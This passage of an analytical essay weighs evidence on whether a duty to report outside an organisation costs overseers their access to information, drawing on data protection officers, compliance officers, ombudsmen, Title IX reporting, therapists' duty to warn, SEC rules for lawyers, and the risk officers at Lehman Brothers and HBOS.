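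The data protection officer has a duty of secrecy under EU or national law, which should reassure colleagues. But the officer is also the data protection authority's contact point, and secrecy does not prevent the officer from consulting the authority about any matter. When personal data leaks, the company itself must usually notify the authority within 72 hours. The officer advises on this and answers the authority's questions, but does not have to decide alone whether to report a colleague's mistake.

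### What the European survey found

In 2023, 25 data protection authorities investigated whether organisations follow these rules. They contacted 61,962 organisations and officers and received 17,490 completed questionnaires, 15,108 from organisations and 2,382 from officers. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, reported the results in *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024).

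| Answer | Organisations | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| The officer is involved or consulted every time | 27.9% | 20.8% |
| The officer is involved or consulted at least 75% of the time | 53.7% | 52.4% |
| The officer always has enough information | 54.7% | 39.5% |
| The organisation follows the officer's opinions very well | 60.7% | 47.3% |

These are averages of national results, so a country with ten replies counts as much as one with 10,257. Most authorities contacted either organisations or officers, so the two columns largely describe different countries. Even so, organisations unsurprisingly rated themselves more highly than the officers did. Answers about compliance were also generally more positive in formal investigations of a few organisations than in anonymous mass surveys.

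On these figures, most officers have fairly good access, but only a minority have the full involvement the law requires. The true position may be worse, because officers cannot count decisions they never heard about. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what counted as involvement, so an officer who learned of a project the day before launch could have answered the same way as one who helped plan it.

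In the survey's median country, about 35% of respondents said that the organisation always recorded its reasons when it went against the officer's advice, and 21% did not know or did not want to answer. On average, almost 17% of respondents said that nobody expected the officer to report to top management at all. Reporting once or twice a year was most common, and even with two reports a year, a company can easily make several important decisions about personal data between them.

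Serious retaliation seems to be rare. Depending on the country, between 0% and 4.35% of respondents said that an officer had been dismissed or penalized for doing the job. More respondents, about 14% in the median country, said that the officer received instructions, despite the ban on them. The EDPB warns that most respondents answered these questions on behalf of the employer. In the median country, fewer than half of the officers worked full time in the role, and of those with a budget, only 47% managed it themselves.

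Lack of time may keep an officer out of decisions as effectively as hostility does. Belgium's authority found that 61.3% of respondents in the public sector thought the officer had insufficient resources, compared with 33.3% in the private sector. Across Europe, public-sector officers were also less likely to have a deputy or a budget. An officer who works alone and part time cannot attend many meetings, even if invited to all of them.

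Some officers are instead too involved. In the median country, a third of respondents said the officer drafted or carried out assessments of the risks of using personal data, which the organisation is supposed to do itself with the officer's advice. This gets the officer into a project early, but the officer must then judge their own work, much like the Australian auditors who had helped manage risks they later had to report on.

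Data protection authorities can fine organisations that exclude their officer up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though in some countries they cannot fine public bodies. EDPB reports that Poland's authority fined an organisation partly for failing to involve its officer. Belgium's authority has also ruled on cases about officers' involvement and their access to top management. An outside authority can therefore protect access as well as threaten it. The survey cannot show which effect is larger, because every officer in it has the same legal link to an authority, so there is no comparison group.

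### When outside pressure raises an officer's standing

Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy on the Ground* (2015) comes closer to an answer by comparing countries. It draws on almost a hundred interviews with privacy officers, regulators and others in the United States, Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. Companies in Germany and the United States had the strongest privacy practices, although German law was much stricter than American law. In France and Spain, where regulators relied on detailed rules, companies concentrated on following procedures.

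The German interviews in *Privacy in Europe* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2013), an earlier article on Germany, France and Spain, are the most useful here because the officers were independent by law and had regular contact with the authorities. The article found that these officers held senior positions and regularly dealt with the board. Some said that independence added to their status. One met the authority every six weeks to two months to discuss projects, policies and complaints. Another brought along managers who rejected the officer's advice so that they could hear the authority's view. Several told the authority about new products before launch, and one explained that officials reacted badly if they first heard about a product from the press.

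In these companies, contact with a regulator seems to have made the officer more useful to colleagues. An officer who knows what the authority will object to can save a manager from an expensive mistake. In the earlier models, managers have more reason to share information with an officer whose advice is more valuable.

But the officers had a lot of control over what the authority heard. One advised never going to the authority with a question, only with a solution. Another preferred to ask officers at other companies first, because the authority might "simply ask too much." Colleagues might have been less open if the officers had been required to report every possible violation. The interviews therefore support a flexible relationship with a regulator more than a strict duty to report.

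A law that protects an internal officer from removal can encourage companies to avoid appointing one. Some officers interviewed said companies preferred to hire an outside data protection officer on contract, because an employee in the role was harder to remove. The interviewees thought these outsiders were much less effective and had less meaningful access to the company. One estimated that more than half of companies had not appointed an internal officer, because the risk of a serious penalty was small.

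Spanish officers were less senior and had less contact with the board. Most were lawyers, and many spent only part of their time on privacy. They usually told business units what the law allowed and had little say in strategy. One said the company had hired them because of a complaint that the chief executive simply wanted to go away. The fine was about $30,000, but the chief executive was more worried about the newspapers. Other officers used stories about competitors' fines and data leaks to get their boards' attention.

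Germany also offers a rough before-and-after comparison. The law had required companies to have a data protection officer for decades, yet the officers said that the role had only recently become powerful. Mulligan and Bamberger, in *Why Are German and U.S. Practices so Similar*, attribute the change to higher fines, the resulting bad publicity, and the spread of laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches. Consumer groups and works councils, which represent employees inside German companies, could then use this information to press for better practice. The officers' legal independence cannot explain the change by itself, since it was much older.

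In this account, the pressure fell on the company and the officer offered a way to deal with it. Making the officer personally responsible for informing on the company could have the opposite effect on access. The evidence also comes from unusually successful officers. Bamberger and Mulligan's earlier study of the United States, *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, interviewed chief privacy officers whose peers had named them as industry leaders, and the German companies had also been identified by others as leading. An officer whom colleagues had shut out would be unlikely to be selected this way.

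### How compliance officers win acceptance

Companies often hire ethics and compliance officers after a scandal or a change in the law, to satisfy people outside the company. For *Legitimating the legitimate*, Treviño, den Nieuwenboer and colleagues (2014) interviewed 40 of these officers and found that they then struggle to be taken seriously inside it. Diepenbrock (2017) gives some of the reasons in a University of Kansas news article, *Ethics and compliance officers face challenges to their legitimacy, study finds*. Many managers assume that they don't hire crooks and so don't need an ethics officer, and it is hard to justify a budget when success means that nothing goes wrong.

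To gain credibility, some of the officers avoided the word "ethics" and talked about integrity or business principles. Others reported figures, such as the number of employees trained or calls to the ethics hotline. Den Nieuwenboer pointed out that more calls could mean either that employees trust the hotline or that more of them are misbehaving. Most of these ways of selling the role are harmless, but they show how much an officer's influence depends on managers who may not have wanted an officer. A follow-up paper, *Growth through ethical identity work* (den Nieuwenboer, Treviño and colleagues, 2024), describes how the role pulls officers between a personal and an impersonal manner with colleagues. A personal manner probably makes it easier for people to confide in the officer, but harder for the officer to report them.

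*The Chief Compliance Officer* (2016), an article in Harvard Law School's magazine The Practice, contains the most direct complaint about external reporting. It draws on interviews with 70 chief lawyers and compliance officers at large American companies. Many of the compliance officers said that people were afraid to talk to them or invite them to meetings because the officers had no duty to keep confidences and legal privilege did not cover the conversation. They also stressed that they needed colleagues' trust to hear about problems early.

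This is good evidence that some officers feel excluded for the reason critics give, but it does not show how often that happens. The author presents the interviews as a way to generate hypotheses. The author also argues against separating compliance from the legal department, warning that an independent officer may have a grand title but little influence. One lawyer turned compliance officer said chief executives would still listen to the chief lawyer first.

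Yet many interviewees said that the two departments worked together openly. Comparing companies that have separated them with companies that have not is also problematic. According to one chief lawyer, several of the first companies to create a separate department did so while resolving a major scandal. Employees who have just been through an investigation may be wary of any compliance officer, wherever that person works in the organisation.

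### Paying compliance staff to go outside

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, to pay whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collected in cases with penalties of more than $1 million. The SEC then had to decide how far to encourage compliance staff to report their own companies. Its 2011 rules generally denied awards to employees whose main duties were compliance or internal audit, though these employees could still report to the SEC.

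The SEC worried about damaging companies' own systems for finding and correcting violations. Compliance staff and auditors learn about possible wrongdoing because colleagues bring it to them or because the company asks them to investigate. With millions of dollars at stake, they would have a reason to take a case to the SEC before the company could deal with it. Employees might then stop confiding in them, and managers might keep them out of investigations. The SEC considered this risk of lost access serious enough to adopt a rule that gives up some tips.

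The SEC also had to consider companies that ignore their compliance staff. Under one exception, these employees can qualify for an award 120 days after giving the information to the audit committee, the chief lawyer, the chief compliance officer or their own supervisor. If those people already knew, the 120 days start when the employee learns of the matter. There is no waiting period if the employee reasonably believes that a report is necessary to prevent substantial financial harm to the company or investors, or that the company is obstructing an investigation.

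Companies therefore get about four months to respond before their own compliance officer has a financial reason to report to the SEC. This should make managers take warnings more seriously. A manager could still try to keep the officer from learning of a violation so that the 120 days never begin, but an ordinary employee who knows about it can go to the SEC immediately and remain eligible for an award. Ordinary employees can also report internally first without losing their priority for an award, if they go to the SEC within 120 days.

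Under these exceptions, the SEC awarded more than $300,000 in 2014 to an employee with audit and compliance duties whose company had failed to act within 120 days of an internal report. The following year, it awarded between $1.4 million and $1.6 million to a compliance officer who had acted to prevent substantial harm. The exceptions have therefore worked for some people who reported externally, but the awards do not show whether colleagues at other companies became more guarded.

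Rewards for whistleblowers may be more attractive where internal warnings have failed for years. In *Money Laundering and Whistleblowers*, Spagnolo and Nyreröd (2021) reviewed several cases of banks with poor controls on money laundering, and considered paying whistleblowers from fines and recovered assets when the failures are severe and long-lasting. The compliance officer in such a bank may already have little access to decisions, so reporting externally may not reduce it much.

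## Ombudsmen and company lawyers

Compliance officers at large American companies complained that colleagues avoided them because the officers had no duty to keep confidences. Ombudsmen and lawyers do have that duty, and both professions argue that people would tell them far less without it. Universities and American states have tested a version of this claim by requiring some of the people others confide in to report what they hear. The SEC considered imposing a similar requirement on company lawyers.

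### What an organisational ombudsman does

"Ombudsman", Swedish for "representative", is a title for two very different jobs. Public ombudsmen investigate citizens' complaints against government bodies and can criticise those bodies openly. Their worldwide association, the International Ombudsman Institute, represents more than 200 such programmes in 100 countries, according to Ombuds Blog's *International Ombudsman Institute Adopts Ethical Principles Guide* (2026).

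An organisational ombudsman works inside a company, university or hospital and privately helps people with problems. Suppose an engineer believes that a manager is hiding failed tests. The ombudsman listens and explains the options, such as talking to the manager or going to the compliance department. If the engineer agrees, the ombudsman may approach the manager or someone more senior. Otherwise, the ombudsman may still raise the problem without identifying the engineer, perhaps by telling executives that staff in several departments feel pressure to hide bad results. The ombudsman later destroys any notes and, if asked, will neither confirm nor deny that the engineer came in.

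The profession's standards come from the International Ombuds Association, whose *Comparison Table for IOA Standards of Practice* (2022) sets a 2009 version beside its replacement, with the drafters' comments. Under both versions, telling the ombudsman about a problem does not count as telling the organisation. This matters because American law may treat a company as knowing what certain employees know, and hold it responsible for doing nothing. An engineer who wants to put the company formally on notice therefore has to complain to someone else. The drafters worded these limits so that federal agencies' reporting requirements would not apply to ombudsmen.

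The 2009 standards allowed an ombudsman to break a confidence only when a risk of serious harm seemed imminent and there was no other reasonable option. The newer version has more exceptions. Ombudsmen may use confidential information to defend themselves against a charge of misconduct, and they must resist disclosing it in outside legal proceedings unless a court or regulator decides that the need for disclosure clearly outweighs confidentiality.

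In return for this freedom from reporting, ombudsmen give up almost all formal power. They cannot make policy, carry out formal investigations or take part in disciplinary decisions. The 2009 standards gave them access to "all information and all individuals" in the organisation. The newer standards restrict this to what the informal role requires, because the drafters did not want to imply that ombudsmen had investigative powers. Managers can usually decline to answer an ombudsman's questions.

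Employees may tell an ombudsman about a problem months before an auditor would find it, but the ombudsman may not be at the meeting where the company decides what to do about it. An ombudsman may sit on a committee as an adviser without a vote. Otherwise, the ombudsman's influence depends on persuading executives to act on a warning, often without being able to tell them its source or details.

The profession also tries to keep ombudsmen separate from colleagues who have to report. The newer standards were a response to growing evidence that some ombudsmen answered to compliance departments, which made it harder to argue that telling an ombudsman was different from telling the company. The American Bar Association's *Resolution 503* (2026) says that an ombudsman who is also a compliance officer would find it nearly impossible to stay independent enough. On this view, an organisation that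 wants both confidential advice and mandatory reporting would need two people.

### Two courts and one ombudsman

An ombudsman can refuse to tell the chief executive who has visited the ombudsman's office, but refusing a court is harder. Before an American trial, each side can usually demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath, unless a legal privilege protects the information. Two federal courts disagreed about whether ombudsmen should have such a privilege, in cases that both concerned the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas and the same ombudsman, Therese Clemente.

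The first was *Kientzy v. McDonnell Douglas Corp* (1991), in a federal district court in Missouri. Mary Kientzy, a security officer, had gone to Clemente after a disciplinary committee decided to dismiss her. The company dismissed her anyway, and she sued for sex discrimination. Kientzy wanted to question Clemente about statements by other employees, including a committee member who had since died.

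The court asked four questions:

- Did people speak to the ombudsman in the belief that she would not disclose what they said?
- Was confidentiality essential to the relationship?
- Did society have an interest in encouraging that relationship?
- Would disclosure damage the relationship more than it would help to decide the lawsuit correctly?

It answered yes to all four. Clemente's office had promised confidentiality to every employee and had refused to show its files on Kientzy to the company. Kientzy could still question the surviving committee members about the facts, though not about what they had told Clemente. But one member had died, so the privilege may have kept her from getting evidence that was not available elsewhere.

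The ombudsman's office was weak. Kientzy had argued that going to the ombudsman was a way of appealing against her dismissal. The court disagreed in a footnote, because the office had no authority to overturn a disciplinary committee's decision and had never succeeded in getting one reversed.

Six years later, the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to recognise the privilege in *Carman v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation* (1997). Frank Carman had lost a management job in a round of layoffs and sued for age discrimination. He asked for Clemente's notes about him and about layoffs in his division. The company argued that no employee would feel comfortable talking to an ombudsman if the conversation could come out in a lawsuit.

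The judges doubted this. They thought an employee's greatest fear would be that the ombudsman was biased towards the company and would repeat everything to management. A legal privilege would not ease that fear, and an ombudsman without one can still promise not to tell management. An employee with a good complaint would generally have nothing to hide from a court, and there was little chance that the conversation would come up in somebody else's lawsuit.

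The judges accepted that managers, by contrast, would probably share damaging information less freely with an ombudsman who had no privilege. But the company had not shown that managers were eager to confess wrongdoing even with a privilege in place, or that ombudsmen were effective at resolving disputes in which managers had broken the law. The court saw no reason to create a privilege if managers would withhold information only in cases that the ombudsman could not have resolved anyway.

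This distinction is also useful for other overseers. An employee with a complaint about a manager mostly fears people inside the company, while a manager who has broken the law also fears regulators and courts. An external reporting duty might therefore lead managers to withhold more from an overseer than their staff would. An overseer who hears from both would still learn about some problems from staff after the managers stopped talking.

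Neither court had real evidence about candour. The 1991 decision noted that Clemente's office had received about 4,800 communications since 1985, but the appeals court pointed out that there was nothing to compare this with. Many of those conversations must have happened before any federal court recognised a privilege for a company ombudsman. People were evidently willing to talk without one, although the company had promised them confidentiality and few of them would have looked up the law.

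The appeals court's decision binds the federal courts in Missouri, including the one that had protected Clemente six years earlier. The profession's 2009 standards described conversations with an ombudsman as privileged. The International Ombuds Association later dropped the claim, partly because it could force ombudsmen to choose between breaking their own standards and making a spurious argument in court.

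In February 2026, the American Bar Association urged states to adopt a model law that would prevent courts from compelling ombudsmen to disclose confidential information, with exceptions such as imminent serious harm or another law that expressly requires disclosure. To qualify, an office would have to follow standards much like the profession's own, including the ban on formal investigations. The International Ombuds Association (2026) has since formed a joint taskforce with the bar association to plan how to lobby for the law. The bar association argues that legal protection would make people feel safer about raising sensitive concerns. That is plausible, but legal protection would do little for an employee whose main fear is the boss.

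### Universities that made their staff report

American universities have run something close to a large experiment in requiring people to report what others confide in them. Under Title IX, a 1972 law against sex discrimination in education, the government told universities that some employees must report sexual assaults they learn about. Most universities went further and required nearly all employees to report, whether or not the student wanted them to. A student who confides in a professor may therefore get an email from a university official the next day.

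The report usually goes to an official inside the university, so the duty is not quite external, but the student loses control of the information in much the same way.

In *Compelled Disclosure of College Sexual Assault* (2018), Holland, Cortina and Freyd took a random sample of 150 university policies, stratified by type of university, and coded which employees had to report sexual assault. Freyd's *Scholarly and Scientific Research Relevant to Required Reporting* reproduces the abstract. According to Mad in America's *Compelled Disclosure of Campus Sexual Assault May Be Harmful for Survivors*, 69% of the policies named all employees and another 19% named most of them.

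The psychologists then looked for research showing that the policies increased reports or helped victims. They found little, and some findings pointed to harm. The sample is good evidence of how common the policies are, but the review covers a small literature, and the lack of evidence for a benefit does not show that the policies silence anyone. Freyd went further than the abstract in the University of Oregon's *Study challenges reasoning behind sexual assault policies*, saying that the data suggested many of the policies were neither safe nor effective.

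*Title IX Mandated Reporting* (Newins, Bernstein and colleagues, 2018), published later that year, describes a survey of 783 students at a large public university where almost every employee had to report. The researchers explained the rule and asked students whether it would make them more or less likely to tell a university employee if another student assaulted them. The paper's abstract gives the 17.2% who said less likely, but 28.9% said more likely, and the rest said it would make no difference.

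The answers depended on whether the student had experienced an assault or attempted assault since the age of 14:

| Effect of the rule on telling an employee | No history of assault (503 students) | History of assault (280 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Less likely | 13.9% | 23.2% |
| No change | 54.9% | 52.1% |
| More likely | 31.2% | 24.6% |

Compared with other students, those with a history of assault had about twice the odds of choosing "less likely" over "more likely". Even so, slightly more of them said the rule would encourage them than said it would discourage them. Some students may tell a professor because they want the university to act, and a duty to report assures them that it will at least hear about the assault.

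These students were predicting their own behaviour, which people often do badly. They took part for extra credit in psychology courses, and most were white women. Asking people how a rule affects them also gives weaker evidence than showing different rules to different groups and comparing their answers.

*A mixed method examination of support* (Holland, Howard Valdivia and Driessen, 2025) describes two 2024 studies that asked students to consider different reporting policies. Sears-Greer and Meston presented students with a hypothetical university where either every employee had to report or every employee was confidential. Students said they would be less likely to report some of the assaults if every employee had to report. Poole and Gray used three short stories with different policies. Students who had experienced assault, and students who thought badly of how the university handled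 such cases, said they would be less likely to report under the strict policy.

The second result suggests that the effect of a reporting duty depends partly on who receives the report. A student who expects the university to be fair has less reason to keep quiet. The 2025 study surveyed 640 students and 405 other adults. Most preferred a policy that required the victim's consent, especially those who distrusted the university. But an earlier public survey by Budd and Frye found majority support for compulsory reporting, so opinion may depend a good deal on whom researchers ask and how they describe the choice.

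A reporting duty can lead fewer victims to confide in an employee and yet increase the number of reports the university receives. Suppose that 40 of 100 victims would tell an employee who needs their consent to report, and that 15 of those 40 would consent. If reporting became compulsory and only 30 victims spoke, the university could receive about 25 reports instead of 15, assuming that 84.5% of employees complied. That percentage is the share of employees in the survey by Newins and colleagues who said they would report; the other numbers are invented. Ten victims would have lost someone to talk to, and others would be drawn into a process they had not asked for.

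More reports may not lead to much more action. Holland, Hutchison and colleagues (2021), in *Reporting is not supporting*, cite research on New York universities in which only about one in four reports led anyone to seek a formal conduct process. They propose that employees should ask victims whether they want to report and follow their wishes. They also mention Callisto, a non-profit whose system lets a victim store a dated account and release it to the university only if someone else names the same person. Unlike an ordinary promise of confidentiality, this addresses a victim's fear of being the only accuser.

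The student figures don't apply directly to companies, because victims may want privacy and control over what happens next, whereas managers who withhold a problem are often protecting themselves. Managers deserve less sympathy and probably have a stronger motive to stay silent.

### Therapists with a duty to warn

Therapists' patients are more like the managers, because the person confiding may be the one who intends to do harm. In 1969, a patient at the University of California, Berkeley, told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the patient. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the patient killed her. In 1976, the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim, which may mean warning that person.

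Other states followed at different times, some requiring a warning and others only permitting one. Griffin Edwards used these differences to study the effect on homicides. *Doing Their Duty* (*Journal of Law and Economics*, 2014) compared changes in homicide rates in states that introduced a duty with changes elsewhere, adjusting for lasting differences between states and for national trends. Edwards estimated that compulsory duties to warn increased homicides by about 5%.

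The proposed explanation is that patients who know about the duty may hide violent thoughts or avoid treatment, and that therapists who fear being sued may avoid dangerous patients. In the second case, the therapist gives up access voluntarily. A therapist can usually avoid having to warn anyone by never asking about violence, much as the chief executive refused to meet the head of internal audit.

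This is the only study here that measures a serious real-world outcome, and its design is better than asking people what they would do. But 5% is a surprisingly large effect, because most killers are not in therapy and would not have been under any law. Suppose, to invent a figure, that people whom therapists might realistically have treated commit one in ten homicides. A 5% rise in all homicides would then mean a 50% rise among that group. Homicide rates also moved sharply in the 1980s and 1990s for reasons that differed between states, such as the spread of crack cocaine, and a statistical comparison may not fully account for these differences. Edwards also did not observe what patients told their therapists. The result is a reason to take the fear of lost candour seriously, but I would not rely on the exact figure.

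### Lawyers and the "noisy withdrawal"

A company's lawyer works for the company and not for its executives, but the executives are usually the people who ask for advice and supply the facts. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which told the SEC to make lawyers report evidence of serious violations to senior people inside the company. In November 2002, the SEC proposed going further. Its plan had three stages:

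1. A lawyer who saw evidence of a serious violation would tell the company's chief legal officer, or that officer and the chief executive.
2. If they did not respond properly, the lawyer would go to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors or the full board.
3. If the board did nothing either, and the violation was continuing or about to happen and likely to do substantial financial harm, an outside lawyer would have to resign. Within one business day, the lawyer would tell the SEC of the resignation and that it was for "professional considerations", and disown any misleading document that the lawyer had helped to prepare for the SEC.

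An in-house lawyer could keep the job but would still have to notify the SEC that they disowned the document. The notice would not describe the violation, but the SEC would know where to look, so people called this a "noisy withdrawal".

The American Bar Association and many large law firms objected, predicting that executives would stop consulting lawyers about doubtful transactions or leave them out of sensitive discussions. Lawyers talk clients out of breaking the law far more often than they resign, and they would then have fewer chances to do so. A lawyer worried about punishment might also notify the SEC too early, like the banks that report innocent customers to avoid a fine.

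Supporters, including several law professors, replied that the duty would apply only after the board had failed to act, a stage an honest company would almost never reach. Companies also need lawyers to prepare securities filings and large deals, so shutting them out altogether would be expensive. New Jersey already required lawyers to disclose some client frauds, and companies there still used lawyers. That reply is weaker than it sounds, because a company can consult a lawyer but leave out the worst facts, or divide a transaction among several firms so that none of them sees all of it.

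For *Rethinking Confidentiality* (1989), Fred Zacharias surveyed lawyers and clients in Tompkins County, New York, about confidentiality. Only about 30% of the clients said they had told a lawyer something they would have held back without a promise of confidentiality. Most said their lawyers had never explained the confidentiality rules to them. If clients don't know the rules, a narrow new exception may not change what they tell their lawyers.

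But a 30% loss matters if it includes the clients with the most to hide. The survey was also small and local, and mainly concerned ordinary people. Company executives deal with lawyers constantly and would have heard about the SEC's rule within days.

Vincent Alexander's *The Corporate Attorney-Client Privilege* is closer to the SEC's problem, because it drew on interviews with company lawyers, outside lawyers, executives and judges in New York. Most of the lawyers and executives thought the privilege encouraged candour. But they had an interest in keeping it, and their opinion does not show how much people would hold back without it. Executives have other reasons to be frank, such as the risk of bad advice. Neither survey tested a rule like the SEC's, under which a lawyer would keep nearly every confidence and break with the client only in an extreme case.

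In January 2003, the SEC adopted the first two stages and left out the third. Lawyers must report evidence of a serious violation up to the board if necessary. They may, but need not, tell the SEC without the company's consent in some circumstances, such as to prevent a violation likely to cause substantial financial harm. The SEC also suggested an alternative to the third stage, in which the company rather than the lawyer would disclose the resignation, but it never adopted either version. Its 2011 whistleblower rules, with a 120-day wait for most compliance staff, similarly give the company a chance to act first.

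The American Bar Association amended its own model rules that August to let a company's lawyer disclose a clear violation outside the company if the board refuses to deal with it and the company is likely to suffer substantial injury. The association continued to oppose making such disclosure a duty.

Because the third stage never took effect, nobody can compare what executives told their lawyers before and after it. The rule that did take effect may also have made some executives more guarded, since a lawyer who goes to the board can get a chief executive fired without contacting the SEC.

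## Bank risk officers

The lawyers who fought the SEC's "noisy withdrawal" rule predicted that executives would leave them out of doubtful transactions. Bank risk officers can be left out even when they have no duty to report outside the bank, as happened at Lehman Brothers in the United States and HBOS in the United Kingdom, which both collapsed in 2008.

A bank earns money by taking risks, such as lending to people who may not repay. The chief risk officer works out how much the bank could lose, proposes limits, and warns executives and directors when part of the bank is close to exceeding one. The officer seldom has the last word. Suppose that an investment firm wants to borrow $2 billion to buy a chain of hotels:

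1. The bank's dealmakers agree rough terms with the client.
2. Risk staff estimate what the bank would lose if hotel prices fell by a third, and add this to the possible losses on its other property loans.
3. If the total is too high, the risk officer presses the dealmakers to lend less or share the loan with another bank, or takes the matter to the chief executive.
4. The bank signs a commitment, and must then provide the money even if the market has turned.

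An officer who first hears of the loan after the fourth step can only suggest selling part of it, perhaps at a loss, or paying for protection against a default. Officers also need to hear about strategy early. If the chief executive has already promised investors rapid growth in property lending, the officer has to argue against that promise every time a large loan comes up.

### Lehman Brothers

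Lehman's bankruptcy in September 2008 was the largest ever filed. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010) reconstructed the firm's decisions for the bankruptcy court from interviews with more than 250 people and about 34 million pages of documents.

Lehman's chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, was short of at least one senior deputy while the bank took on the risks that ruined it. Valukas found that from August 2006 to June 2007 nobody was in charge of credit risk, the risk that borrowers and trading partners will not pay. The top job in market risk, the risk of losses from price changes, was empty throughout 2007 and 2008. Even so, the risk department had about 450 professionals by 2008, some of whom sat on the trading floors, and others in the industry thought it one of the best.

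In 2006, Lehman began to keep more of the property and loans that it had previously acquired mainly to resell. Its chief executive, Richard Fuld, believed that other banks were making good profits this way and that Lehman was missing out. The change risked leaving Lehman with assets that it would struggle to sell in a downturn.

The firm's main control was its "risk appetite" limit, the amount it could lose in a year and still make an acceptable profit. At the end of 2006, Antoncic wanted to raise this limit from $2.3 billion to $2.6 or $2.7 billion. The executives settled on $3.3 billion, apparently as a compromise, and changed the calculation method to justify it. Antoncic also wanted to enforce a separate limit on the size of any single loan for a corporate takeover, but Fuld and two other executives overruled her. In 2007, she told two colleagues that the total of these loans was growing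 too large. When one said he liked all the deals, she replied that he could like one or another, but not all of them at once.

In these disputes, Antoncic knew what the firm was doing and lost the argument. Better access would not have helped her much.

The purchase of Archstone, which owned more than 88,000 apartments, comes closer to a loss of access. Lehman and a partner agreed in May 2007 to buy the company for about $22 billion. Two senior committees considered the deal repeatedly and made its sponsor bring in another bank to share the cost, but Lehman's risk managers told Valukas that they had minimal input. Apparently nobody systematically worked out in advance how the deal would affect Lehman's risk relative to its limit, although the deal was so large that Lehman would obviously exceed it. The risk managers did know about the deal, since one of them wrote to Antoncic about it on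 7 May, five days after Lehman and its partner made a non-binding offer and three weeks before they announced the purchase.

Some of the risk department's information also didn't reach the executives. Lehman's regular stress tests, which estimate losses in a crisis, left out commercial property and private equity. In mid-2008, an experimental test that included them put the maximum loss at $9.4 billion, of which $7.4 billion came from the previously excluded assets. Senior management never received the results.

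In Knowledge at Wharton's *The Good Reasons Why Lehman Failed*, Antoncic says that by late 2006 and early 2007 "I was just sidelined." Her account is less dramatic than the widely repeated story that Lehman's executives sent her out of the room when the conversation turned to risk. Others at the firm support her account in general terms. A few days before the bankruptcy, one executive wrote of a history of "end arounds" on risk decisions. The Center for Public Integrity quotes Lehman's former UK communications director as saying that it was hard to stand in the way of deals the firm had put on a fast track. Executives probably did bypass the risk department sometimes, but in the best-documented conflicts they heard Antoncic's objection and went ahead.

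In September 2007, Lehman announced that Antoncic would move to a new post dealing with governments and financial officials, and that the finance chief, Chris O'Meara, would take over risk in December. Fuld said the changes would make better use of people's strengths (RTTNews, *Lehman Shifts CFO Chris O'Meara To Head Global Risk Management*). O'Meara's successor, Erin Callan, was interviewed by the government's inquiry into the financial crisis. According to the summary in *Interview with Erin Callan, Former CFO of Lehman Brothers* (Knaus, 2010), she was offered the finance job in February 2007, and the firm kept the reshuffle secret for months after she accepted. The offer therefore came soon after the dispute over the limits and before Archstone, which is consistent with a reprisal but does not prove one.

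In a talk reported by CFO magazine, the risk specialist Mark Williams said that Lehman fired Antoncic and chose a replacement who was friendly to Fuld and had no formal training in risk. Lehman actually moved Antoncic to another post, so "fired" is too strong. Williams's description of the replacement, O'Meara, also leaves out that O'Meara had significant concerns about the size of the property business, according to the risk manager who wrote to Antoncic in May.

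No external duty seems to have contributed to Antoncic's removal. Lehman, not Antoncic personally, had to describe the firm's risk controls to the SEC, and Lehman staff met the SEC every month. Lehman also replaced the head of its bond and lending business, Michael Gelband, in May 2007, partly because Fuld thought him too slow to expand. Gelband ran a business rather than overseeing one, so opposing growth evidently put people at risk of removal whatever their job.

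A duty to report might not have helped much. According to the SEC's notes of a July 2007 meeting, one of Lehman's risk managers described the risk appetite limit as a true limit, and Antoncic said much the same. Lehman had not yet counted its largest stake in Archstone, which would have put it over the limit. The SEC told Valukas it knew Lehman had exceeded the limit, but did not second-guess business decisions as long as staff had raised the matter with senior management. Antoncic later said there was "no whistle to blow", because the decisions were poor but legal. A duty to report violations, like the one proposed for lawyers, would not have covered those decisions.

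The directors might not have acted even if they had known sooner. They had agreed in January 2007 that Lehman needed to take more risk to compete. Management waited until October to tell them that the firm had been over its risk limit for more than four months. Several directors said afterwards they would have wanted more information about such problems but would not necessarily have acted on it.

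### HBOS

HBOS was a British bank formed in 2001 by the merger of Halifax and the Bank of Scotland. It nearly collapsed in 2008, and Lloyds took it over with government support. Paul Moore had been HBOS's head of group regulatory risk, responsible for checking that the bank obeyed the rules of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator.

In a memorandum to Parliament's Treasury Committee in February 2009, Moore said he had told the board that the bank was growing too fast and that its sales culture was out of balance with its controls. He said the finance director had prevented the minutes from properly recording this warning, and that executives had behaved threateningly towards him and his team. The chief executive, James Crosby, removed him in late 2004. Moore said his replacement was a sales manager who had never worked in risk. He brought a whistleblowing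 claim, which HBOS settled in 2005 on condition that he kept quiet.

HBOS said instead that Moore had lost his job in a reorganisation and that his allegations had no merit. The accounting firm KPMG had investigated them for the bank in 2005 and had not upheld them. The FSA considered KPMG's report and took no further action. Moore objected that KPMG was also the bank's auditor and so had a reason to avoid embarrassing it. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that KPMG was wrong. Crosby also rejected the allegations, though he resigned as the FSA's deputy chairman the day after they became public.

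Later inquiries supported Moore's general picture of a weak risk department. *An Accident Waiting to Happen* (Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, 2013) called the risk function "a cardinal area of weakness" at HBOS. The divisions held the real power over risk, and successive group risk directors lacked experience in risk management. Like internal auditors waiting for a management job, they knew that their next promotion would probably come from elsewhere in the bank. The regulators' 2015 report on HBOS's failure also criticised the bank's controls and its directors for not challenging management.

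Neither inquiry tried to determine why Moore lost his job, and the bank's failure does not establish the reason. Moore warned mainly about selling to ordinary customers, but the heaviest losses came from lending to companies, particularly on commercial property, where HBOS lost about £25 billion between 2008 and 2011. Keeping Moore might have improved the bank's general attitude to risk without preventing many of those loans.

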